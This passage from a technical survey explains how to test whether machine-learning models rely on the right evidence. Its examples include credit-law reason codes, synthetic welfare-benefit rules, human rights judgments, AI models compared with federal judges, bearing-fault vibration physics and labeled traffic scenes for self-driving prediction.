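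Some of these prohibitions limit how a fact may be used instead of banning it entirely. A lender with a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, but may not count old age against an applicant of 62 or over. A reference specification would list age as a permitted input, with a limit on the direction of its effect. Similarly, a lender may not refuse people because their income comes from public assistance, but may consider how long that income is likely to last.

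The Act also requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

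Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons by listing the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The two methods can rank the factors differently. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for length of employment and 30 for payment history. If people who only just passed average 35 and 40, the shortfalls are 15 and 10, and employment comes first. If all applicants average 38 and 50, the shortfalls are 18 and 20, and payment history comes first. The choice of method matters when a system scores dozens of factors, because the commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons. Nguyen described the same problem for attribution methods.

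The treatment of proxies has recently changed. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, published a rule that took effect on July 21. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, it makes three major changes:

- It asserts that the Act does not cover disparate impact, the harm that an apparently neutral practice does to a protected group.
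- It weakens the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It makes it nearly impossible for commercial lenders to run special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

None of these removes the duty to give reasons, which is in the Act itself.

The change on disparate impact affects what a tester would have to check. Suppose a model never receives an applicant's race but relies on postcode, and therefore refuses more Black applicants than white applicants with the same ability to repay. A tester can't detect this by swapping the race field, because the model doesn't have one. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask about race. If disparate impact counts as discrimination, testers have to compare outcomes between groups and examine the permitted inputs. If it doesn't, a lender that deliberately chose postcode as a substitute for race would still be discriminating, but one that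 let an algorithm find the same pattern would have a much stronger defense.

The courts have not yet settled which reading is right, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether they will agree with the Bureau. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington, DC, on May 27. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced another suit, filed in Massachusetts on October 29 by the National Urban League and an association of community developers. Anyone now writing a specification for a credit model should record which reading of the Act it follows.

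### Testing a model against a known rule

When a legal rule is completely explicit, researchers can run a controlled experiment in which they generate cases from the rule, train a model on those cases, and check whether the model has learned each part of the rule. Steging, Renooij and Verheij did this for three sets of rules in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), building on a 1993 study by Trevor Bench-Capon.

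Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit that helps elderly people visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant has to meet six conditions:

- The applicant has reached pension age, 60 for women and 65 for men.
- The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
- The applicant is the patient's spouse.
- The applicant is not absent from the UK.
- The applicant has less than £3,000 in capital.
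- The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an outpatient.

These conditions use 12 facts about each applicant. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant facts, generated 2,400 cases, half of them eligible, and trained small neural networks to predict eligibility. The networks were right about 99% of the time, but they had not learned the conditions on age and distance.

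The networks could score so well because ineligible applicants failed 4.1 conditions on average, so a network that ignored distance could still reject nearly all of them for some other reason. Checking only four of the six conditions was enough to classify 98.95% of the cases correctly. Bench-Capon therefore generated harder cases, in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. On these, the accuracy of a network with one hidden layer fell from 99.25% to 72.25%.

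Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software and added a dedicated test set for each of the two troublesome conditions. In the distance set, for example, every applicant meets the other five conditions, so only distance and the type of patient can decide the case. These are the results for networks with one hidden layer:

| Training cases | Accuracy on ordinary cases | On cases that fail exactly one condition | On the age test | On the distance test |
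|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, with ineligible ones failing exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half the applicants in the distance test were eligible, so the network in the top row did no better than guessing at random. Changing the kind of training data helped much more than adding more of the same kind, which helped a little. In the changed data, ineligible applicants failed only one condition, so a network had to use every condition to classify them all correctly.

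The dedicated tests also show how a network gets a condition wrong. Even after training on the harder cases, Bench-Capon's networks began to accept women at about 45 and men at about 50. They had learned to favour older people but had set the age thresholds about 15 years too low. The new networks, trained on 50,000 of the harder cases, set the thresholds correctly. They also learned both conditions almost perfectly when Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant facts, so the conditions themselves were not too hard to learn.

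The real law in the study is the Dutch rule on when somebody has to pay for damage. It has five conditions built from ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,024 possible cases. One condition is imputability, meaning the act can be attributed to the person through fault, by law or by common opinion. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about 35% of the possible ones, scored 98–99% on ordinary test cases. But when an act was not imputable and every other condition held, the network with three hidden layers gave an average output of 0.875, when the correct answer was 0. Steging and colleagues conclude that it wrongly predicted a duty to pay in 87.5% of such cases and had largely ignored imputability.

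That figure may be too high. They also report accuracies of 91–94% on the imputability test, in which one case in eight was not imputable. If, as they report, the networks made no mistakes on the other cases, the networks were wrong in roughly half to three-quarters of the cases that were not imputable. Either rate would be a serious fault, and ordinary testing would miss it because imputability alone decides only 16 of the 1,024 possible cases. A network that ignored imputability would still be right in 98.4% of them.

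These experiments are the clearest demonstration that checking a network against a specification can expose faults that its accuracy doesn't reveal, but they leave out most of the difficulty of legal work. The networks received imputability as yes-or-no facts, whereas lawyers in a real case would argue about whether the act was the defendant's fault. Building a dedicated test also requires cases that meet every condition but one, which are easy to construct from ten yes-or-no facts but hard to construct from 40 pages of testimony.

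The same fact can also have different roles under different legal rules. Sex is a required input in the welfare example, because British pension ages differed for men and women when Bench-Capon wrote, but it is a prohibited input in a US credit decision.

### Marking the decisive facts in human rights cases

In real judgments, the decisive facts are scattered through the prose, so a lawyer has to mark them case by case. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) compared such markings with the passages that two automatic methods identified as a model's reasons. The model, a version of LEGAL-BERT (a language model trained on legal text), predicted from the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases whether the Court had found a violation. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.77.

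They first had to build a new dataset because the labels in older ones were wrong. In one, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labeled "no violation" were labeled correctly. Most of the others were applications that the Court had declared inadmissible without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. A model trained on those labels could have learned to recognize inadmissible applications instead.

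One of the automatic methods, MaRC, searches for a short set of passages that is enough to preserve the model's prediction and whose removal undermines it. The other, ISR, applies several attribution methods to each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

Expert A, a lawyer, marked the passages that supported the outcome in ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A read only the facts, but knew which right was at issue and that the Court had found a violation. The markings are therefore a case-level specification made by someone who already knew the outcome, and they cover only grounds for finding a violation.

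Expert B then saw the passages from Expert A, MaRC and ISR without the rest of the case, and judged whether each set, taken together, supported the existence of a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one. MaRC's passages failed both tests in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed both in nine. Expert A's passages were sufficient far more often, although they contained less text than MaRC's (3,959 tokens, or word fragments, compared with 5,183).

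MaRC had nevertheless done well on faithfulness, scoring 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness on the rescaled measures described earlier. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, and passages chosen at random scored 0.25 and 0.45. But MaRC chooses passages by optimizing for these same two properties, which partly explains its lead. In another test, the researchers removed the highest-ranked words, retrained the model and measured how far its performance fell. ISR did better than MaRC on this test, though neither method had the best result.

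The main problem with the passages was that Expert B could not understand them. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or parts of dates and paragraph numbers. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, which concerned a disputed flat and an eviction, ISR returned 25 fragments that Expert B dismissed as random words. A reader can't tell from such fragments whether the model based its predictions on a legally irrelevant fact or the method cut a relevant fact in half.

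Some of the longer passages did make legal sense. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, which concerned a years-long lawsuit over the sale of a flat, MaRC picked out passages about hearings that the court had adjourned because the defendant did not appear. Those adjournments are plainly relevant to whether the proceedings took too long.

Namazov and colleagues originally planned a step that would have let them distinguish an unreadable reason from a wrong one. Their guidelines asked experts to judge each passage on its own and label the unsupportive ones as irrelevant, incomplete, pointing to the opposite conclusion, or relevant but unhelpful. In an earlier round with five cases, experts found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. The researchers then dropped this part of the evaluation, including the labels, because single passages conveyed so little.

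A fairer comparison would extend each machine-selected passage to the full sentence or paragraph before showing it to Expert B. If the passages still failed, that would be better evidence that the reasons were bad. The test also needs some cases in which the Court found no violation. The Court found violations in all ten cases tested, so we don't know whether Expert B would have rejected a readable but one-sided set of facts from a case the government won.

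The researchers also asked three language models to do Expert B's job. The best, Llama 3.1, reached a kappa of 0.40 with Expert B on sufficiency. With only 30 sets of passages, the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.71, which is too wide to justify replacing the lawyer.

### Precedent and sympathy

Swap tests don't need a lawyer to mark passages. Legal scholars had already run them on human judges, so people and models can be tested against the same specification. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case.

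The case came from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported forces that committed atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things:

- Precedent: judges received an earlier decision that required specific direction, which favored reversing the conviction, or one that did not, which favored affirming it.
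- Sympathy: the defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

Combining these gives four versions of the case (a 2×2 design). Precedent is legally relevant, although the judges did not have to follow it. Sympathy is supposed to be irrelevant to guilt. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students, and Posner and Saran gave each version to GPT-4o 25 times. The percentages below, calculated from their reported results, show how often each group affirmed the conviction.

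| Version of the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent favors affirming, sympathetic defendant | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Precedent favors affirming, unsympathetic defendant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Precedent favors reversing, sympathetic defendant | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Precedent favors reversing, unsympathetic defendant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges were significantly more likely to affirm the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and precedent had no significant effect on them. Precedent affected the students and GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. The judges' sympathy effect comes almost entirely from the top two rows, with only about eight judges per version. Oddly, the judges affirmed more often when precedent favored reversing.

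GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than the phrase "applies precedent correctly" in the paper's abstract suggests. It affirmed 76% of the time even when precedent favored reversing. Posner and Saran suggest it may lean toward affirming because most real appeals fail. If so, it was relying partly on a general fact about appeals that does not belong in the specification for this case.

The sympathy test has its own flaw. It changed the defendant's nationality, remorse and later conduct together, so the judges might have reacted to any of them. A judge might also think that remorse is evidence of the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime, which would make it legally relevant, though none gave that as a reason. And remorse is often a proper consideration in sentencing, so it is irrelevant only to the question of guilt.

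None of the judges' written explanations mentioned sympathy. Like the model that chose between two candidates for a nursing job, the judges could be influenced by a fact they left out of their stated reasons. This limits what a model can learn from published opinions, because opinions contain the accepted reasons, and the effect of sympathy shows up only when someone compares decisions.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, its decisions showed no effect of sympathy and no longer showed an effect of precedent. Sympathy did have an effect when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. But by their account, the model agreed more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, the reverse of what the judges had done. A model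 can evidently follow a specification in one role and violate it in another.

The researchers also tested four newer models that could read all the documents in full, each at two settings for randomness. In three of these eight tests, the model favored the sympathetic defendant, as the judges had. In one, it favored the unsympathetic defendant. Sympathy made no significant difference in the other four, including both tests of Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model.

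Earlier models had received summaries of the longest documents, and Posner and Saran suspect that summarizing removed the cues about sympathy. But by their own account, they summarized the precedent and the trial judgment. The cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word, so the summaries can't have removed them. The fuller documents may still have changed how the models used the cues.

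### A rule, a standard and a cap on damages

Because the war crimes case was unusual, Posner and Saran (2026) turned to a more ordinary dispute in *Silicon Formalism*. They repeated an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law governed a car accident. The injured passenger had suffered $750,000 in non-economic damages, such as pain and disfigurement. Nebraska law allowed her to recover the full amount, while Kansas law capped it at $250,000.

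The correct choice depended on where the court sat. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a flexible standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic. In every version, the accident happened in one state and both people lived in the other, so the rule and the standard required different laws.

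The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no significant effect on either.

| Decision-maker | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

An overall score can hide the reason for a failure, as it did in the welfare experiment. GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule. It apparently chose the state where the parties lived, whatever the law required. Its overall score of 50% doesn't mean it was guessing, and a test that used only South Dakota's standard would have given it a perfect score.

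The judges' 52% also combines different results under two laws, with 10 of 13 judges choosing correctly under Wyoming's rule but only 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the other 26 were all wrong. The standard tells courts to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centered. A comment in the legal text behind it says that a shared home state is "likely" to matter most for damages, which leaves room for exceptions. For these cases, the experiment compared the judges' decisions with a specification stricter than the law.

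Some of the 26 did make a plain mistake. The driver had moved to South Dakota after the accident, and 14 of their opinions treated the two people as living in different states, although the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. GPT-4o made the same error in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. A good specification for this task would therefore require the driver's home at the time of the accident and mark his later home as irrelevant.

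Other judges may have wanted to avoid the cap. When the law pointed to Kansas, only 9 of 28 judges applied Kansas law, but when it pointed to Nebraska, 23 of 33 applied Nebraska law. The opinions give this explanation some support, since two judges who avoided the Kansas cap under Wyoming's rule invoked a public policy exception. The sample is too small to establish that the judges disliked the cap, and Posner and Saran don't claim that it does. If they did dislike it, they were responding to the consequences of their choice for a badly injured woman, which would have been the same however sympathetic she was.

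### Does ignoring sympathy make a better judge?

A formalist judge decides by legal rules and precedents alone. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, policy and the people in front of them, and many realists think judges should. A formalist writing a specification would mark sympathy as irrelevant, and by that standard GPT-4o did better than the judges in the war crimes case.

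The argument for the formalist specification is that people who have done the same thing should get the same verdict, however likable they are. Posner and Saran mention a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee. A statistical model could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. This was partly because many judges had also considered the seriousness of the charge, which kept people in jail against the purpose of the statute.

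Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that GPT-4o was the better judge. They argue that its decisions resembled those of law students, so anyone who considers it better than the judges would have to consider students better too. Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, asking the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

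This argument has two weaknesses. Students lack experience in managing trials, assessing witnesses and handling unfamiliar law, which are good reasons not to make them judges, but that doesn't mean they are worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. Some newer models also resemble the students only loosely. Gemini 3 Pro's rates of affirming differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 60 for the judges'.

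The realists' better argument is that legislators can't foresee every case. A judge who bends a rule to avoid an absurd or cruel result may be doing what the legislature would have wanted, and may keep the public's confidence in the courts. On this view, GPT-5's perfect record on choice of law could be a fault, because a model that never departs from a rule will also apply it when the result is indefensible. But the experiments don't show that the judges departed from the law in the right cases. In the war crimes appeal, they were more lenient toward a man with better manners and a different nationality, and in the accident case many simply got a date wrong.

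The law already permits some of the flexibility that realists want, and a specification can too. Under a fixed rule such as Wyoming's, the specification could mark the size of the award as irrelevant. Under an open standard, it could let the model consider whether a result would be unjust, require the model to state when it relied on that, and still exclude the likability of the parties. Lawyers would disagree about which facts to allow, but they would do so in public and before the verdict, whereas the judges' sympathy was discovered only through an experiment.

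Posner also objects that some cases are so close that they could go either way. For those, he told the audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." No list of relevant facts can answer this objection.

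## How do engineers derive the expected evidence?

Engineers can sometimes calculate the evidence a model should use instead of asking experts to vote on it. For example, a machine's dimensions and speed determine how often a damaged part will knock against another, so anyone who accepts the mechanics will calculate the same frequency. No such formula exists for other tasks, such as predicting how a car will move through traffic, so people have to mark the evidence, much as physicians and lawyers do.

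### The frequency of a bearing fault

A ball bearing lets a shaft turn smoothly inside a machine. Its balls roll between an inner ring, which turns with the shaft, and an outer ring, which stays still. The surfaces they roll on are called races. If the outer race has a pit, every ball knocks as it passes over, and a sensor on the housing records the vibration. The knocks repeat at these rates:

outer-race fault frequency = (n/2) · f · (1 − (d/D) · cos φ)

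inner-race fault frequency = (n/2) · f · (1 + (d/D) · cos φ)

The symbols mean:

- n: the number of balls.
- f: the shaft speed in revolutions per second (Hz).
- d: the diameter of one ball.
- D: the diameter of the circle through the centers of the balls.
- φ: the contact angle, which is how far the line of force through a ball tilts from a plane at right angles to the shaft.

Both formulas assume that the balls roll without slipping. When φ = 0, cos φ = 1 and the balls touch the inner race (D − d)/2 from the center of the shaft, where the surface moves at π·f·(D − d). Because the outer race stays still, the center of each ball travels at half that speed. One circuit around the shaft is π·D long, so each ball completes (f/2)·(1 − d/D) circuits per second. Each ball crosses a pit in the outer race once per circuit, so multiplying this rate by n gives the first formula. A pit in the inner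 race turns with the shaft and passes each ball f − (f/2)·(1 − d/D) times per second, which equals (f/2)·(1 + d/D). Multiplying by n gives the second formula.

With 9 balls, a shaft speed of 30 Hz, d/D = 0.2 and φ = 0, each ball circles the shaft 12 times per second, so the balls strike an outer-race fault at 9 × 12 = 108 Hz. The inner ring overtakes each ball 18 times per second, so the balls strike an inner-race fault at 9 × 18 = 162 Hz. These frequencies are close to the 107.55 and 162.45 Hz that *CS-SHAP* (2025) lists at the same shaft speed for a widely used set of recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU).

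A model needs the shaft speed to interpret the knocks, even though speed doesn't indicate whether a bearing is damaged. If the same shaft turns at 20 Hz, the inner-race frequency is 108 Hz, so knocks at 108 Hz mean an outer-race fault at one speed and an inner-race fault at another.

A constructed specification for this bearing could look like this:

| Evidence unit | Role | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
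| Rate of repeated knocks | Required | At 30 Hz, a rate of 108 Hz favors an outer-race fault and 162 Hz an inner-race fault |
| Shaft speed | Required | Both expected rates change in proportion to it |
| Load on the shaft | Permitted | May affect how strong the knocks are, but not which fault they indicate |
| Vibration peculiar to one bearing or test rig | Prohibited | None |

Engineers derive the first two rows from the formula, but they choose the last based on what the task requires. Maintenance crews replace bearings, so the model has to diagnose bearings it wasn't trained on.

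The formula predicts how often the knocks occur, not the much higher frequency at which each knock makes the metal ring. In one CWRU recording of an inner-race fault, for example, *CS-SHAP* identifies vibrations near 2.7 and 3.5 kHz that grow and fade at the inner-race frequency. Engineers therefore often extract the envelope, the rise and fall in the strength of the vibration, and look for the fault frequency there. A tester who only filtered 108 Hz out of the raw recording might leave most of the evidence in place.

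The formula also doesn't cover everything. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019) warns that looseness or outside vibration can hide the expected frequencies, and that simultaneous faults can produce sums and differences of them. Real balls also slip a little, so each frequency needs a tolerance. According to *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025), CWRU recordings of healthy bearings and of damaged balls lack the clear repeating pattern of the other two classes. The calculation therefore gives a tester much less to look for in those two classes.

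### Do neural networks use the fault frequencies?

A network should also work on unfamiliar bearings if it relies on the rate of the knocks, but it should fail on them if it has learned to recognize individual bearings. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings.

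They divided the CWRU recordings of damaged bearings into 12 groups, one for each combination of four loads and three fault sizes. Each group had one recording each of an inner-race, an outer-race and a ball fault. They trained a network on one group, then tested it on the same bearings under other loads and on different bearings. They ran similar tests with collections from Paderborn and Ottawa. The table gives the average AUC for networks that received the raw vibration signal.

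| Test recordings | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar bearings | 0.632 | 0.543 | 0.873 |
| Familiar bearings in a new condition | 1.000 | 0.869 | 0.902 |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.999 |

In the middle row, the new condition is a different load for CWRU, a different combination of operating settings for Paderborn, and more severe damage for Ottawa. Only some of the Ottawa test recordings came from familiar bearings.

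The unfamiliar CWRU bearings also had faults of a different size, so the drop from 1.000 to 0.632 isn't due only to the change of bearing. But fault size does not appear in the formula, so a network that relied on the rate of the knocks should have stayed accurate despite both changes. Vieira and colleagues also found that one network's most influential internal features responded similarly to recordings of the same bearing under all four loads, but inconsistently to other bearings with the same type of fault. On unfamiliar bearings, this network scored 0.948 for inner-race faults but only 0.539 for outer-race faults, so it may have learned something general about inner-race faults.

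These networks had little chance to learn the general rule, because each CWRU network was trained on only one bearing per fault type. In other experiments, training on more bearings improved the results even when the total number of training samples stayed the same. Giving the network the envelope instead of the raw signal raised its score on Paderborn bearings not in the training set from 0.543 to 0.770, but hardly helped on CWRU.

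Building the physics into a model doesn't always make it more accurate. Vieira and colleagues also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on calculated features that included the strength of the vibration at the fault frequencies. On unfamiliar bearings, the forests scored higher than the best network on CWRU (0.851 to 0.745) but lower on Paderborn (0.698 to 0.796) and Ottawa (0.856 to 0.931). The features also included general statistics of the signal, so the higher score on CWRU can't be credited to the fault frequencies alone.

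Published accuracy figures rarely help settle the question. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found none that reported keeping the training and test bearings separate. Eight divided the recordings at random, nine divided them by operating condition or a similar variable, and one didn't explain how it divided them. All reported results above 94%. In a simulation where no legitimate method could exceed 90.3% accuracy, a simple classifier exceeded that limit when tested on bearings that were also in its training data.

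Some researchers have instead checked whether attribution scores fall on the expected frequencies. *Towards NeuroAI* (2023) describes a network whose internal map of important inputs gave more weight to the fault frequencies than to the shaft frequency. That is encouraging, but a swap test would provide stronger evidence. A tester could add simulated knocks to a recording of a healthy bearing at a shaft speed of 30 Hz, first at 108 Hz and then at 130 Hz, which matches neither race. A network that uses the fault frequencies should report an outer-race fault only in the first case. Such a test looks practical, since *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) already uses simulated resonances to explain a network's predictions.

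Another approach is to have the network output a frequency that anyone can check. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, argue that engineers have no theoretical value to compare an attribution map with. Their network outputs a fault frequency along with its diagnosis, and software compares that frequency with the value from the formula. The average error was about 6 Hz, which is small compared with the 54 Hz gap between the two fault frequencies in the example above. A large mismatch suggests that the diagnosis is wrong.

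The mismatch identified wrong diagnoses with an AUC of 0.970 on one dataset and 0.871 on another. The network's ordinary confidence score did better on both, at 0.983 and 0.969, although the mismatch still helped find errors among high-confidence diagnoses. Agreement with the formula also doesn't prove that the network used the knocks. The stated frequency is another output, so a network that recognized a bearing could produce both the right diagnosis and the matching frequency.

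### When physics gives no exact value

In more complicated systems, such as weather, physics may identify the relevant inputs without determining how much each should count. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) examined a network's forecast for a point in the path of Hurricane Laura, six hours after landfall in August 2020. The network predicted temperature well, and its attribution scores pointed mainly to nearby temperature six hours earlier. It predicted rainfall badly, and moisture and wind, which are known physical causes of rain, barely appeared in the ranking of inputs. Rainfall over the previous six hours was not among the top ten.

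Lucatelli and colleagues suggest that the network, which works on a coarse grid, may have fallen back on correlations between rain and large-scale air circulation. They reasonably present this as a hypothesis to test, since it rests on one forecast. A meteorologist could confidently list moisture as required evidence, but couldn't calculate what share of the attribution it should receive. Large-scale circulation also influences rain, so prohibiting it in the specification would exclude a valid signal.

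### Marking the road users that affect a driver

Self-driving cars need to predict how traffic will move. Mechanics limits how quickly a car can brake or turn, but it doesn't determine which pedestrians and other cars a driver will react to. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, therefore had human labelers watch 20-second scenes recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars and mark every road user whose presence affected the car's driving.

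Roelofs and colleagues had five labelers watch each scene and counted a road user as causal if at least one labeler voted for it. They also told labelers to include doubtful cases. They planned to delete all other road users from the scene, so they preferred keeping an irrelevant cyclist to deleting a relevant one. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene counted as causal. About 24% of these had only one vote, so a majority rule would have shortened the list noticeably.

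The researchers then deleted all the non-causal road users from the models' input and kept the car's actual path as the correct answer. Each model proposes six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the actual path and the closest of the six. If the labels are right and the model relies only on the causal road users, the deletions should not change the error, but it changed by an average of 25–38%, depending on the model.

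The 25–38% figure counts improvements as well as deteriorations, so it doesn't mean that the errors grew by that much. For a model called MultiPath++, the error changed by an average of 0.141 m per scene, but predictions improved in 43% of the scenes, so the overall error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, or about 5%.

Part of the change probably comes from the size of the edit, since deleting most of the road users leaves an unusually empty scene. This is a common problem with deletion tests. When the researchers deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the average change in error across the models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 m, compared with 0.145 m when they deleted the causal ones. The models were therefore much more sensitive to the road users that people had marked as causal, but the others also affected them.

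Some of the remaining sensitivity may be defensible. After the deletions, some predicted paths broke the rules of the road map, which suggests that the models had been using other vehicles to infer where a car could drive. A parked car can be good evidence of that even if no driver reacts to it. But the models also received a detailed map, so they shouldn't have needed the parked cars, and an engineer might reasonably rule them out as evidence.

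Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, criticize the labels for omitting indirect effects. If the first car in a queue of six brakes, the last will eventually have to slow down, but the instructions asked labelers to mark only the car directly ahead. They also object that people judged road users individually, while the test deleted them in groups. Two pedestrians who block the same path, for example, are redundant evidence, because the path clears only if both are removed.

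To measure such effects, they used a simulator of pedestrian crowds that can replay a scene with one person removed. The simulated pedestrian often changed course when more than two neighbors were removed, even though removing any one of them alone made no difference. This supports the objection to group deletions, though simulated crowds may behave differently from traffic.

Rahimi and colleagues also compared how far six prediction models misjudged the effect of removing one neighbor. The average error was 0.024–0.049 for neighbors with no real effect and 0.330–0.724 for those with a direct or indirect effect. They conclude that the models were already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbors. But the small errors are weak evidence that the models could tell the two kinds of neighbor apart, because a model that ignored every neighbor would also make almost no error on the irrelevant ones,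 and the model they examined most closely underestimated the effects of the neighbors that did matter.

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) used the Waymo labels to test two newer models. Deleting the non-causal road users changed the error by 12.7% in one model and 17.0% in the other, while deleting the causal ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. The study also used an attribution method to work out whether each road user made the predictions better or worse. The ones people had marked as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to help. These results are compatible, because a road user can strongly influence a prediction and still make it worse.

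The researchers also trained one model five times, changing only the random seed, and found that which road users helped varied between the five copies nearly as much as if they had been picked at random. Auditors who find that one copy complies with a specification therefore can't assume that the next will, and they should repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model.

Engineers can also use the labels in training. Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++ on scenes from which they had randomly removed some non-causal road users, but its sensitivity to the full deletion fell only from 38.0% to 37.0%. Other researchers have tried changing the model's design. For example, *Curb Your Attention* (2024) uses the same kind of deletion to test a model built to filter out irrelevant road users.

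### Specifying steps instead of inputs

Some engineering specifications list the steps of a calculation. The benchmark in Gull, Safder and colleagues' *ENGTRACE* (2025) contains 150 problem templates from chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that chooses realistic numbers, writes a question, and calculates the answer along with every intermediate value. The researchers call these values milestones, and they measure how many of them a model's solution contains:

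milestone coverage = milestones reached / all milestones

Suppose a question describes a bearing with nine 8 mm balls on a 40 mm circle, a shaft speed of 30 Hz and a contact angle of zero, and asks for the outer-race fault frequency. The milestones might be the ratio d/D (0.2), the number of circuits each ball makes per second (12), and the final answer (108 Hz). A model that puts the numbers straight into the formula would write 0.2 and 108 but not 12, so its coverage would be 2/3 even though its method is sound. Gull and colleagues acknowledge that coverage measures how closely a solution follows the template's route, not whether the solution is free of errors.

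Physics may determine the right answer, but people can still make mistakes when they write it down, so even textbook physics needed careful review. Three experts in each of the five branches checked that branch's 30 templates, mixed with four that contained deliberate errors, without knowing which were which. All of the experts rejected all four. Language models had already screened the templates, but in the first round a majority of the experts rejected 15 of the 147 that had passed. It took six rounds for the experts to approve all 150 unanimously. The expert review by Havaldar and colleagues did not use deliberate errors to check its reviewers.

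The experts' agreement on approving templates was 0.589 by kappa and 0.914 by another measure. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every item receives the same verdict, and the other measure is less sensitive to this problem.

Gull and colleagues also had three experts label each of 300 solutions step by step. The automatic check of the final answer matched the experts' verdict on 93.0% of them. But in solutions with correct answers, the checks caught only 36% of the steps that the experts had marked as flawed. The researchers also planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The checks that compare numbers caught none of these, and four language models asked to judge the steps each labeled at most about a third of them as errors.

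The milestones were more informative about wrong answers. Eleven models scored between 0.808 and 0.988 on final answers. The wrong answers from the four weakest models contained 46–59% of the milestones. Experts attributed most of the wrong answers they read to calculation mistakes.

Engineers can list the steps a good derivation contains or the inputs that should change the answer. A model could write every milestone in the bearing problem and still give a different answer when the question names a different manufacturer. Its milestone coverage on the original problem would not reveal this. A network that turns vibration directly into a diagnosis writes no steps, but testers can still change its inputs.

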